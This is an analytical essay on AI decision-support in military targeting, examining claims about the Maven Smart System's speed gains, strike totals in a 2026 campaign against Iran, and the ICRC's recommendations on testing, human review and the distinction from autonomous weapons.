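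The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) wrote that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of the cell for time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

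Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, without attributing quotations to them, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The paper is mainly about how the army and its contractors built the system. It does not define "performance" or give any times, target counts or error rates for either cell.

The figure for 2003 may also include far more than a targeting cell. According to the U.S. Air Force, the entire air operations centre had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003. That is close to Probasco's figure of 2,000, which suggests that the comparison uses the whole centre, although she does not give a source. The centre ran a campaign of 1,801 aircraft and 41,404 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), and its staff had to organise refuelling, airspace and rescues as well as targeting. It ran 842 missions against time-sensitive and other dynamic targets in 30 days, or about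 28 a day.

The 20 people in the exercises had a narrower job and used practice targets. The headcount also probably leaves out help from the software engineers who worked alongside the soldiers and from the 21 or more companies that contributed to the system.

A large saving is still plausible. Before Maven, army staff who coordinated artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images and passed requests along by hand. Maven highlights images for analysts, then sends their requests to the decision-maker and on to the firing unit. Much of the gain may come from sending the requests electronically, which ordinary workflow software could do without AI.

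Even if the new cell matched the 2003 cell, it might not be choosing the right targets. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions in 2003, 102 were against targets that the Air Force classed as weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq, though some of these missions may have targeted missiles that could have carried them.

### The tenfold and fivefold gains

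Two other widely repeated figures come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Katrina Manson interviewed for her book on Project Maven. The official said computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. The agency supplied Maven's vision models, so the official was describing the results of the agency's own work.

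Others have repeated the figures as different measures. CSIS describes a tenfold and then a further fivefold increase in "targeting speed", while GZERO Media (2026) says the system could "process" 1,000 and then 5,000 targets a day. A system might process 5,000 targets by sorting them into a list, before anyone has validated them or found aircraft to attack them.

The starting figure of "fewer than 100" is also doubtful as a limit on how many targets US forces could hit in a day. Airwars notes that the United States opened its 1991 air campaign against Iraq with strikes on 150 targets, long before Maven existed. The figure makes more sense as the number of new targets staff could find and prepare in a day. If the official meant that, computer vision may have made finding targets much faster, but nobody has published the data needed to check. The highest daily total US officials have announced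 for the Iran campaign is "more than 1,000", compared with the figure of 5,000.

### The strikes on Iran

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that total on 2 March 2026 for the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Caine gave other reasons, describing the attack as the result of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against those targets, as quoted in the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). US forces had spent 30 days moving aircraft, munitions and two aircraft carrier groups into place, and more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave.

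In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson said the 1,000 targets on the first day did not "have to be because of AI". Central Command had told her that it was using AI tools, and her other reporting identified Maven as one of them. This confirms that AI was in use, but does not establish how many of the targets the force could have struck without it.

The later totals suggest that the first day was exceptional. The 72-hour figure below is from Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026). The 13-day figure is from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which CENTCOM later updated for 29 days. Caine gave the last total on 8 April, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Most of the totals are minimums, so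 the daily averages are approximate.

| Days since the start | US targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | more than 1,700 | 350 |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 | more than 13,000 | 220 |

Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, attributes the high first-day total to Central Command's long-standing target list. The pace then eased, probably to save expensive long-range missiles. It rose again between days 7 and 10, once Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to use cheaper bombs, then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Park adds that the original list was probably running out, and that it takes time to identify new targets, validate them and plan the attacks. If so, the work people had to do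 on new targets was still limiting the campaign's pace while Maven was in use, although a shortage of aircraft or bombs could have produced similar daily totals.

The US campaign in Yemen also suggests that software alone does not determine the pace. Central Command had Maven by 2024, but in its 2025 campaign against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, US forces took 52 days to strike a little over 1,000 targets, about as many as they struck on the first day in Iran. The two campaigns had different aims and involved different forces.

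A high total does not require AI either. The 2003 campaign averaged 663 aimpoints a day for 30 days, compared with about 342 targets a day over 38 days in Iran. The 2003 figure would be lower if it counted targets instead of aimpoints, but the campaign was still very large, and the coalition had many more aircraft than took part in the first wave in 2026. In Iran the number of targets also roughly followed the number of flights. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 of each in the first 29 days. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that the White House counted only 10,200 air sorties in 38 days, so CENTCOM and the White House must define a flight differently.

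Caine said 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they appeared after aircraft were in the air. That is about 105 a day, the figure most relevant to fast decisions, because staff had to deal with those targets during the flight. The other 9,000 or so could have been on a list for hours or years.

### "Hours and sometimes even days into seconds"

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the campaign, made the strongest official claim about how much time AI saves on a task. In a video released on 11 March, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said that AI could cut work that once took "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds. He did not name a system or a process, but he had just been talking about sifting through large amounts of data. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

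The claim is easy to believe for a search through thousands of images or documents, but it would be surprising for a whole targeting cycle, which may include waiting for a drone to reach the target or a witness to answer a phone. Cooper's statement is consistent with the rest of the cycle taking as long as before.

Palantir's executives have made broader claims. Pigman reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive, said a system that cuts the time from detection to attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, told Bloomberg TV that the war was the first large combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive" (interview in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026). Neither gave measurements, and both were describing their own company's product. The limit on Palantir's Pentagon contract for Maven passed $1 billion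 in May 2025. CSIS's more detailed account also relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

### A ten-hour example

Suppose, using invented times, that a force needs ten hours to get from a first report to an approved attack. Staff spend five hours gathering data, two validating the target and two planning the attack, and the commander takes an hour to decide. New software makes gathering 50 times faster (the tenfold gain multiplied by the fivefold one) and planning 20 times faster.

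| Step | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 300 | 6 |
| Validation | 120 | 120 |
| Planning | 120 | 6 |
| Decision | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 600 | 192 |

The cycle now takes 3.2 hours. It is only about three times faster than before, even though the software made two of its steps 50 and 20 times faster. Validation and decision now take 94 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent.

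Better software for gathering and planning can barely help any further. If both took no time at all, the cycle would still last three hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.7, the factor cannot exceed 3.3, however large s becomes.

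If the commander wants to cut the cycle to one hour, gathering and planning still take 12 minutes, which leaves 48 for validation and decision, down from 180. If both shrink in proportion, the staff have 32 minutes to validate the target and the commander has 16 to decide. A one-hour cycle was impossible before the force bought the software, because gathering alone took five hours. The software made the goal seem achievable, but most of the remaining cuts have to come from the time the staff spend validating and the commander spends deciding.

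Some of those cuts may be harmless. Software can compare coordinates with a no-strike list in seconds, and a lawyer can start work before the analysts finish. Other checks take a minimum amount of time that software can't reduce. If a drone needs 40 minutes to reach the furniture warehouse, the staff can't get a new look at the building and still validate it in 32 minutes.

The example also leaves out waiting time. According to CSET, US forces still plan deliberate air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. Saving 6.8 hours at the start may therefore not make an attack planned on that cycle happen any sooner. CSET suggests that AI could shorten this cycle too, which would remove some of the waiting time in which staff might now notice an error.

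### Minutes of review per target

The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the length of the cycle. If a force prepares 1,000 targets a day and has 20 reviewers on duty at all times, it has 28,800 minutes of reviewer time a day (20 × 1,440), or 28.8 person-minutes per target.

That time has to cover everyone who reviews a target. If an intelligence analyst, an operations officer and a lawyer review it separately, they have 9.6 minutes each. The time also has to cover the proposals they reject. If they reject half, they have to review 2,000 to approve 1,000, and the time for each proposal falls to 14.4 person-minutes.

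The same 20 reviewers would have 72 person-minutes per target at 400 targets a day, and less than six at 5,000. Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 person-seconds per decision. That may be plenty for dismissing a tractor that a model has labelled as a tank, but it is very little for deciding whether a warehouse is a weapons store.

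If the force instead insists on 60 person-minutes per target, its 20 reviewers can handle 480 a day. If the software proposes 1,000, the backlog grows by 520 every day. The force can fill 42 posts instead of 20, leave proposals unexamined or shorten the checks. Shortening the checks would let it attack all 1,000 without adding reviewers, but the harm may not be visible until something goes wrong.

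This calculation has several limits:

- It is not an estimate for Iran. Central Command has not published the number of its reviewers. The 20 here comes from the size of the exercise cell, where most people had jobs other than review.
- Keeping 20 posts filled round the clock takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If the force has only 20 people in total, each working eight hours, the average falls to 9.6 person-minutes.
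- Staff may have reviewed many targets long before the day of the attack. The 1,000 struck on the first day in Iran could each have had weeks of attention, or almost none that was recent.
- An average conceals large differences. An air base may need little time to identify and hours to plan, while a house may need days of observation.

### The military case for speed

For some targets, a late decision is useless. In 2003, the U.S. Air Force gave the "fleeting nature of some targets" as one reason for its special process. A launcher that leaves at 40 kilometres an hour could be almost seven kilometres away after ten minutes and 20 after half an hour. The search area grows with the square of the distance, so it is nine times as large after half an hour as after ten minutes. Tracking the launcher continuously would avoid the search, but would require a drone or another sensor for each launcher.

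Delay also exposes people to enemy fire. According to Cooper, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the 2026 war. At least seven US troops had died by 11 March. Park reports that launches fell sharply after the first four days, partly because of attacks on launchers and stocks, though Iran may also have been saving its remaining missiles. Klare writes that US military officials value Maven's speed in selecting targets because it lets them disable Iranian forces quickly and keep them from rebuilding.

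Speed can also protect civilians near the target. A force that attacks a launcher in an empty field does not have to decide whether to bomb it an hour later, when it may be beside a block of flats.

These arguments are strongest for launchers, vehicles and troops in contact with the enemy, and much weaker for most fixed targets. The White House's count for Iran included 1,450 industrial targets, and a factory will normally still be there after another day of checking. Surprise, among other reasons, can justify striking many fixed targets quickly once the war starts, but it does not require staff to rush the validation of a list they have had for years.

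For targets that can wait, a force could use the saved time for checking. In the ten-hour example, the software saves 6.8 hours. If the commander kept the ten-hour cycle, validation could take 8.8 hours instead of two, enough for another drone flight and a search for a second source. If the commander used half of the saved time for validation, validation would take 5.4 hours and the cycle would still fall to 6.6 hours. The force could also wait for the situation to become clearer, which militaries call tactical patience.

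Drew Cukor's claim that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data supports this reply. If software does most of the collecting, the same analysts could study each target far more closely. CSIS agrees, writing that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is possible if the number of targets stays the same, but CSIS does not measure rigour or judgement.

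Commanders and political leaders can also use the time saved to demand more targets. Klare reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review each target. Manson's reporting, as summarised by GZERO Media, suggests that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding as the process gets faster. Central Command has published how many targets it struck in Iran but not how long its staff spent checking them, so the public record does not show how much of the saved time went to validation.

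## What the ICRC objects to in rapid deployment

Armed forces can also be quick to adopt the software itself, before they know how often it goes wrong in the war they are fighting. The lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, wrote that AI "is hastily deployed" to gather intelligence and to help militaries select and engage targets. Her article appeared on the ICRC's blog, but she wrote it as an outside expert who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. She advises against relying on these systems for targeting. The ICRC shares many of her worries but accepts their use under conditions.

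### The case against relying on the systems

Viveros Álvarez thinks the long diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from software that armies already use. She expects this software to affect far more lives, especially in cities, because it can propose targets faster than ever before.

Suppose staff working by hand choose 200 targets in a year and get 5 per cent of them wrong, which leads to 10 mistaken attacks. With software they choose 5,000 and get only 1 per cent wrong, which leads to 50 mistaken attacks. The number of mistaken attacks rises fivefold even though the error rate falls by four-fifths. This comparison assumes that the force would not have made the other 4,800 attacks without the software. If it would have bombed the same places with less information, the software has reduced the harm.

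Several of the faults she describes come from the training data. If an armed group unlawfully uses one ambulance to carry fighters, a system might start treating all ambulances as legitimate targets. Biased data might lead it to count every civilian man as a combatant. She also worries about synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real examples. When one AI model produces the data for training another, people may not understand what went into the first model or what the second learned from it.

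Synthetic data can help, though, if developers test the trained system on real data. Stein and colleagues added AI-generated camouflage to their training pictures, and their detector did better on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

She also distrusts published success rates, because some systems keep learning from new data, which changes their accuracy. That is a good objection to those systems, but many models don't change until someone installs an update, so a success rate can be valid for that version in conditions like those of the test. Outsiders can rarely check either kind of system, since armed forces often withhold the details on grounds of national security.

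She bases her charge of haste on the lack of adequate standards for testing and review before deployment. She does not trace how any one army tested a particular system, so she is judging the field as a whole. Some of her reasons would also count against relying on human analysts. No training data will ever be perfect, as she says, but analysts make mistakes too, and a commander has to compare the software with the alternative. She ends by demanding effective human judgement before and throughout every operation, and elsewhere asks for legal reviews as rigorous as those for weapons. Both demands would make little sense if armies stopped using the systems.

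### How the ICRC's position developed

The ICRC set out its general approach in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, published in 2019 and updated in 2021. It called for a "human-centred approach", in which AI tools help people decide rather than replace them. It wanted people to keep control above all over decisions that put lives at risk and fall under IHL. The paper already covered military decision-making in general, but the ICRC described autonomous weapons as the "immediate concern".

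By 2024 the ICRC was more specific about targeting. In *We must adopt a human-centered approach*, a speech from about the middle of that year, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said AI was speeding up decisions about whom or what to attack "in ways that surpass human cognitive capacity", and argued that this made the decisions worse. The ICRC's 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL discussed errors that spread between systems and the danger of approval without scrutiny. The ICRC's consultation with the Geneva Academy that year examined how people under stress come to rely on a machine.

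The ICRC's fullest statement is its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, which has an annex of 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems. The ICRC explicitly accepts there that commanders may use such tools, and says careful use could improve compliance with IHL and reduce risks to civilians. One example it gives is software that estimates civilian casualties, which some states already use as one source of information on proportionality. It also suggests tools that would track civilian populations and alert troops to their presence, or recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and ambulances.

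Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, was much less hopeful when she addressed the Security Council later in 2025. In the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, she said promoters of new weapons had always claimed the weapons would be more humane. They had advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War and called blinding lasers less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. She said today's most technologically sophisticated wars had brought civilians "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation".

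This history is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing a vendor. It is weaker evidence that the technology caused the devastation, because those wars also differ in aims, rules of engagement and the number of people living where the fighting is. Blinding lasers are also an odd example, because states banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so nobody learned whether the promise would have held.

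#### The statements of 2026

In June 2026, Elyse Mosquini, the ICRC's permanent observer to the UN, said in the ICRC's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* that AI accelerates decisions, "sometimes reducing the time available to meaningfully verify targets or assess proportionality". She added that people grow more distant, physically and conceptually, from the effects of their decisions.

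In October, Droege called for rules on autonomous weapons in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* quotes her as asking for "clear, binding rules setting clear limits". Spoljaric also addressed autonomous weapons in November, before a UN conference on conventional weapons. She disputed the claim that new military technology is more humane and precise, according to the German radio report *Staaten müssen autonome Waffen regulieren* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026).

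Her speech to the Security Council on 24 November, *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), is more directly relevant to decision support. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad and the Iranian newspaper Javan report her as saying that AI is already making military operations faster and larger, with catastrophic consequences for civilians. She said people must still assess every attack, no matter how accurate a system is or how well it complies with IHL. A lower error rate would therefore address some of the ICRC's concerns, but the ICRC would still call for human assessment.

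She also said the ICRC does not want to stop all military uses of AI. It wants states to agree on rules for developing and using the technology, because otherwise armies will keep testing it in battle while civilians bear the consequences of trial and error.

### Why haste worries the ICRC

The ICRC's objections would also apply to a system that an army introduced slowly, but haste makes most of the problems worse. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC says that AI works best with a clearly defined goal and representative data, and that both are rare in war. Good data from one conflict may not fit another. Even data from the right place can lose their value soon after the fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. The enemy may also try to deceive the software, and the ICRC mentions tampering with data as one method.

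The ICRC worries that such systems will make more unforeseen errors and will repeat or amplify biases based on age, gender, ethnicity or disability. With machine learning, users may find it difficult or impossible to understand why a given input produced a given output, which makes mistakes harder to catch. For example, an officer who sees only a score for a house can't tell that the software flagged it because of one phone number, and so won't know to ask who has the phone now.

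Errors can also pass from one system to another when several contribute to one decision, as with the wrong database entry for the furniture warehouse. Testing each program separately may not reveal this, because the ranking software may work perfectly with the data it receives. A force rushing to deploy a system is more likely to test only the part it has just bought.

People are supposed to catch these mistakes, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is often stronger under pressure. The ICRC fears that someone will act as a "human rubber stamp" and launch an attack based solely on the software's output, without assessing the other information reasonably available. Officers described something close to this with Lavender, though the IDF disputes their account.

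Finally, the ICRC warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, for combatants as well as civilians. Suppose a border radar wrongly reports a missile launch and software recommends striking the launcher within four minutes, but a second radar needs six minutes to show that nothing was launched. If the commander strikes within four minutes, the other side sees an unprovoked attack, and its own software may recommend a reply just as quickly. The ICRC does not cite a war that started or spread this way.

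### The recommendations and one wartime update

The ICRC addresses its recommendations to states, developers and the people who use the systems or order their use. Some recommendations use the word "must" and describe what the ICRC considers legal duties, while others are advice. Few include numbers. For example, the ICRC asks for "particularly stringent" standards of reliability but sets no maximum error rate, test size or minimum review time.

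One software update in the invented town shows what following them would involve. The armed group has noticed that drones follow its trucks, so it starts moving rockets in ordinary white delivery vans. The force's software can identify only the trucks. Troops have captured 40 vans with rockets inside, and developers use footage of those vans to train a new model in four days. The model flags similar vans based on night journeys, heavy loads and stops near known weapons stores.

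#### Deciding whether to use it

The ICRC asks armed forces to consider the specific task, the context and the quality of the data, and to decide whether to use a tool at all before they work out how. Here the commander wants to find vans that contain rockets, but the model finds vans that resemble the 40 in the footage. If troops captured all 40 in one district, the model may have learned the habits of that district's drivers. The force could leave vans to its analysts, or let the model direct drones towards a van without proposing it as a target.

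The ICRC believes AI decision support should have no part in nuclear command and control. For other tasks, the ICRC wants armies to use a system only where they have rigorously tested and reviewed it.

#### Testing with realistic civilians and users

The developers test the model on 30 civilian vans, and it wrongly flags none of them. A model that wrongly flags 9.5 per cent of civilian vans would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting the same result (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a town with 2,000 civilian vans, such a model would flag about 190 of them.

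If a model wrongly flags a fraction f of civilian vans, its chance of making no mistakes in a test on n civilian vans is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5 per cent when n is about 3/f. The developers therefore need to test the model on about 300 civilian vans, with no false flags, to be reasonably confident that its false-flag rate is below 1 per cent, and on about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1 per cent.

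The vans in the test also have to resemble those in the town. The ICRC asks for tests with realistic civilian presence, activities and reactions, and with an enemy who tries to deceive the system. A test on 300 vans filmed at noon might not include bakers, who drive before dawn, or aid workers, who carry heavy loads to the same places every week. The group could start loading its vans at noon once it learns what the software looks for.

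The ICRC wants developers to consider how people will use the system, including whether they will trust it too much. One way to test this is to give officers a target list to which 20 civilian vans have been secretly added, with the same deadlines as in real operations. With the same model, two vans get through if the officers reject 18, but 15 get through if they reject only five. A force that tests the model without the officers cannot know which result to expect.

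#### Re-testing and legal review

The ICRC asks for a new test whenever a system's intended use changes or a modification alters its function or effects. The van update does both. The developers also need to check that the software still recognises trucks, because improving a model at one task can make it worse at another. When Liezenga and colleagues trained a model further on aerial footage, it got better at that footage but worse at footage from the ground.

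Developers should record the limits of their tests for users. An officer ought to know, for instance, that nobody has tested the van model in rain.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I separately requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that this requirement covers decision-support systems when they form part of a weapon system or of the process in which a force expects to use one. It wants lawyers to take automation bias into account and to update the legal review when the system changes. Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, likewise argues that states should keep reassessing AI as they change its software or add data and sensors.

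The lawyers reviewing the update have to judge whether these officers, using this software under these deadlines, can tell rocket vans from bakers' vans well enough to comply with the law, not whether one white van is a lawful target. The results of the officers' trial would help them more than a description of the algorithm.

#### Training and tactical patience

Users need to know how the system produces its output and where it is weak, and the ICRC wants training to continue with realistic exercises. The school strike at Minab illustrates the danger of misunderstanding a tool. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Before using the van update, officers would have to learn that a flag means a van resembles the captured ones, not that anyone has seen a rocket.

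"Tactical patience" is the ICRC's term for a practice that armed forces had long before AI. It may involve slowing down at certain points in planning and decision-making to leave time for careful thought. For example, a force might require a drone crew to follow each flagged van to its next stop before asking for permission to attack. Waiting 25 minutes could save a driver's life if the crew then sees him unloading bread.

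Waiting can also make things worse, for instance if the van does contain rockets and reaches a crowded market during those 25 minutes. The ICRC leaves the armed forces to decide where to slow down, which is sensible because targets differ so much. But a pause helps only if staff can learn something new during it, which an officer can't do by looking at the same score for another ten minutes.

#### Suspending a faulty system

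The ICRC wants a timely and objective review after each use, covering how reliable the output was, how people responded to it and what happened to civilians. Suppose the force examines its first 15 attacks on flagged vans and finds that three of the vans were carrying flour. The ICRC would want the force to suspend the function that flags vans until developers had fixed it, tested it again and put it through another review.

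The force can prepare for that by keeping the old version ready when it installs the update. Staff can then return to the old version within minutes, although it will miss rocket vans again. Khachatryan also suggests that systems fall back on a cautious mode, such as surveillance only, when the situation is uncertain. The model could then keep directing drones towards vans but stop proposing them for attack.

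If the vehicle tests take three days, the officers' trial one day, and the legal review and training another, the update reaches the operations room after nine days instead of four.

### The case for deploying sooner

Five days of checks is a long time while rockets are falling on a town, and the checks may still miss something because laboratory tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in a war. Maven's developers learned in Somalia that their algorithms mistook clouds for school buses. The ICRC accepts that real use is informative, so it wants reviews after attacks and new tests when the results are poor. Spoljaric objects that civilians are harmed while militaries learn this way.

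Field use is also a poor test unless somebody counts the mistakes. It may be impossible to tell what a burnt-out van was carrying, so a force can make the same mistake for months and learn nothing. A safer way to get field evidence is to run the update on live drone video and store its flags without anyone attacking on the basis of them. Analysts then investigate a sample. No civilian dies because of a mistaken flag, but the method takes up analysts' time and cannot show how officers will behave when they have to decide whether to act on a flag.

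Delay is a more serious difficulty, partly because of the ICRC's own point about data. If the enemy keeps changing its habits, the old version gets worse while the force tests the new one. The delay can also harm civilians, both those the rockets hit and those near a target that better software would have identified as a bakery.

The disagreement depends on whether the checks would prevent more civilian deaths than the delay would cause. As a rough example, suppose each day without the update leads to 0.2 civilian deaths on average, so a five-day delay leads to one. Suppose also that the checks have a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious fault, which would otherwise kill five civilians before anybody noticed it. The checks would then save 1.5 lives on average and be worth the delay. If the chance were only 10 per cent, they would save 0.5 lives and would not be worth it.

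These numbers are invented, and nobody would know the real ones precisely, but they suggest that the amount of checking should depend on the change. A correction to how the map displays dates is unlikely to kill anyone and should not wait five days. Adding a new class of target is much riskier, especially if every unit receives the same faulty version on the same morning. The ICRC's recommendation allows for this difference, since a modification does not by itself call for a new test if it leaves the system's use, function and effects unchanged. Even if the average were favourable, a commander would still have to do everything feasible to verify each van.

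An army can also do much of the work for these checks before it needs the update. In peacetime, it can film civilian vans, design the officers' trial and prepare its lawyers. *The impossibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), another post on the ICRC's blog, calls time "a scarce commodity in warfare" and insists that armies be ready to leave an untested system unused. Armies will face that choice less often if they do this work in advance.

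*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary, responds differently to the pressure for speed. It argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of human oversight if they want to choose targets at machine speed, but that they should redesign it rather than abandon it. Allied governments, it argues, should agree now on which judgements people must make. It also recommends using the technology that speeds up targeting to improve scrutiny. For the vans, that could mean a second program that searches for evidence of an innocent explanation, such as a bakery's delivery route.

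Some governments may reply that existing law is enough. The ICRC's position on decision support is closer to this view than its speeches suggest. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC treats existing IHL as the starting point and asks for new legal instruments, guidance or policy only "where necessary". The duties to verify targets and take precautions apply to every attack, whatever software the planners use.

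The existing law on testing is weaker. Article 36 binds only the parties to the protocol, although Khachatryan notes that other countries often carry out similar reviews. It does not prescribe a method, and no international body checks the results, which states seldom publish. A government can also deny that a planning tool is a "means or method of warfare". Viveros Álvarez doubts that such reviews are adequate for AI. A state could therefore follow its own reading of the law and still deploy the van update after testing it on 30 vans.

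### American and British rules

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The Pentagon's February 2020 ethical principles for AI also cover decision-support software. They call for testing a system within its defined uses throughout its life, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The ICRC later made very similar recommendations on re-testing and suspension.

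Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, sets out more detailed American rules. It requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions, and further testing after changes to their software. But the directive covers weapon systems, so a program that only proposes targets to an officer may fall outside it.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put much more weight on speed. It set a goal of making the newest commercial models available to the department within 30 days of public release. It treated testing and certification as possible obstacles to rapid fielding, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. It also directed officials to regard moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

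The strategy left the law of war in force and did not forbid testing. A month is long enough for the checks in the van example, but a new general-purpose model may affect dozens of tasks, from summarising reports to drafting strike plans. Each task would need its own test, and another model may arrive before the staff have finished.

Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. The Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, and requires teams to assess a system's risks and to test and evaluate it throughout its life. Under both British and US policy, the van update should be tested before officers use it. In the United States, since January 2026, its sponsors can ask the board to waive any part of that testing that only policy requires.

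## Why the ICRC treats decision support separately from autonomous weapons

Suppose the model that flags rocket vans passes every test. The force could show the flagged vans to an officer, who decides which ones to attack. It could also load the model onto armed drones that attack any van the model flags. The ICRC wants a treaty to govern weapons like these drones, but relies on existing law and its own recommendations for the officer's software.

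### Who chooses the target

In a position paper, the ICRC (2021) explained that an autonomous weapon, once activated, strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user does not choose the specific target, and does not know what it will be or exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

With decision support, a person chooses the specific target, even if software found it, ranked it and proposed a bomb. The distinction from autonomous weapons does not depend on how advanced the technology is. Some experts class landmines as crude autonomous weapons, although they need no computer. Even the most advanced language model is decision support if an officer reads its output and picks the target.

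A map of detections is clearly decision support. Maven's screen may show 60 yellow boxes labelled "truck", but nothing happens to any truck until a person picks it for attack.

A ranked target list is also decision support, although the software has more influence here. An officer who sees the top 20 buildings out of 5,000 will probably never consider the rest. But the officer can reject the top-ranked building, and the ranking alone does not start an attack. The classification does not depend on how carefully the officer checks the list. If the accounts of 20-second checks with Lavender are right, it was still decision support, because a person approved each target.

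A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has something to attack. With some, a person watches the video and picks the target, but others can attack radars autonomously. Suppose an officer sends one to search 400 square kilometres for two hours and attack any radar whose signal matches an enemy type. The officer knows of two enemy radars, both in empty fields, and estimates civilian harm from those two alone. An hour later the enemy switches on a third beside a clinic, and the munition dives at it. The munition is an autonomous weapon because the officer chose the area, the period and the type of target but not this radar.

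Decision support is hardest to separate from autonomous weapons when a target list goes straight to a weapon. Suppose software adds the coordinates of suspected rocket launchers to a list, and a computer fires a gun at each new entry. The list alone would be decision support, but connected to an otherwise ordinary gun it becomes part of an autonomous weapon, because no person chooses the targets. In 2021 the ICRC warned about such networks, in which identification software triggers separate weapons.

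If an officer had to approve each entry before the gun fired, the list would be decision support again. A 30-second countdown during which the officer could cancel would not be enough, because the gun would fire even if the officer were looking at another screen. The ICRC treats the power to veto an attack as a way of supervising an autonomous weapon, and says almost all existing autonomous weapons have a human supervisor.

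### Why the remedies differ

People who use an autonomous weapon have to judge whether an attack is lawful before they know exactly what the weapon will hit. They may be able to make that judgment if the weapon behaves predictably and they use it in a small area for a short time. If they cannot predict what will trigger it, they cannot know whether it will strike soldiers or civilians. The ICRC considers such unpredictable weapons already unlawful but wants them explicitly banned.

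The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and began calling for international limits in 2015, but until 2021 it left open whether the limits should be legally binding. It now wants a treaty that would:

- ban autonomous weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do;
- ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, and to situations without civilians or civilian objects;
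- limit how long they operate, over how wide an area and how many attacks they make;
- require, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A furniture warehouse full of rockets or a delivery van is one only because of how the armed group is using it. Under the ICRC's proposal, a person would have to choose each van as a target, and a force could not use autonomous drones against the vans however well the model had done in its tests.

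The radar-hunting munition could remain lawful, but only within much tighter limits. Suppose the force confines it to four square kilometres for 15 minutes, which is one square-kilometre-hour. The original mission covered 400 square kilometres for two hours, or 800 square-kilometre-hours. If surprises such as the third radar are equally likely at any place and time, the munition will meet 1/800 as many of them on average. The force would need a better idea of where the radars were before launching the munition.

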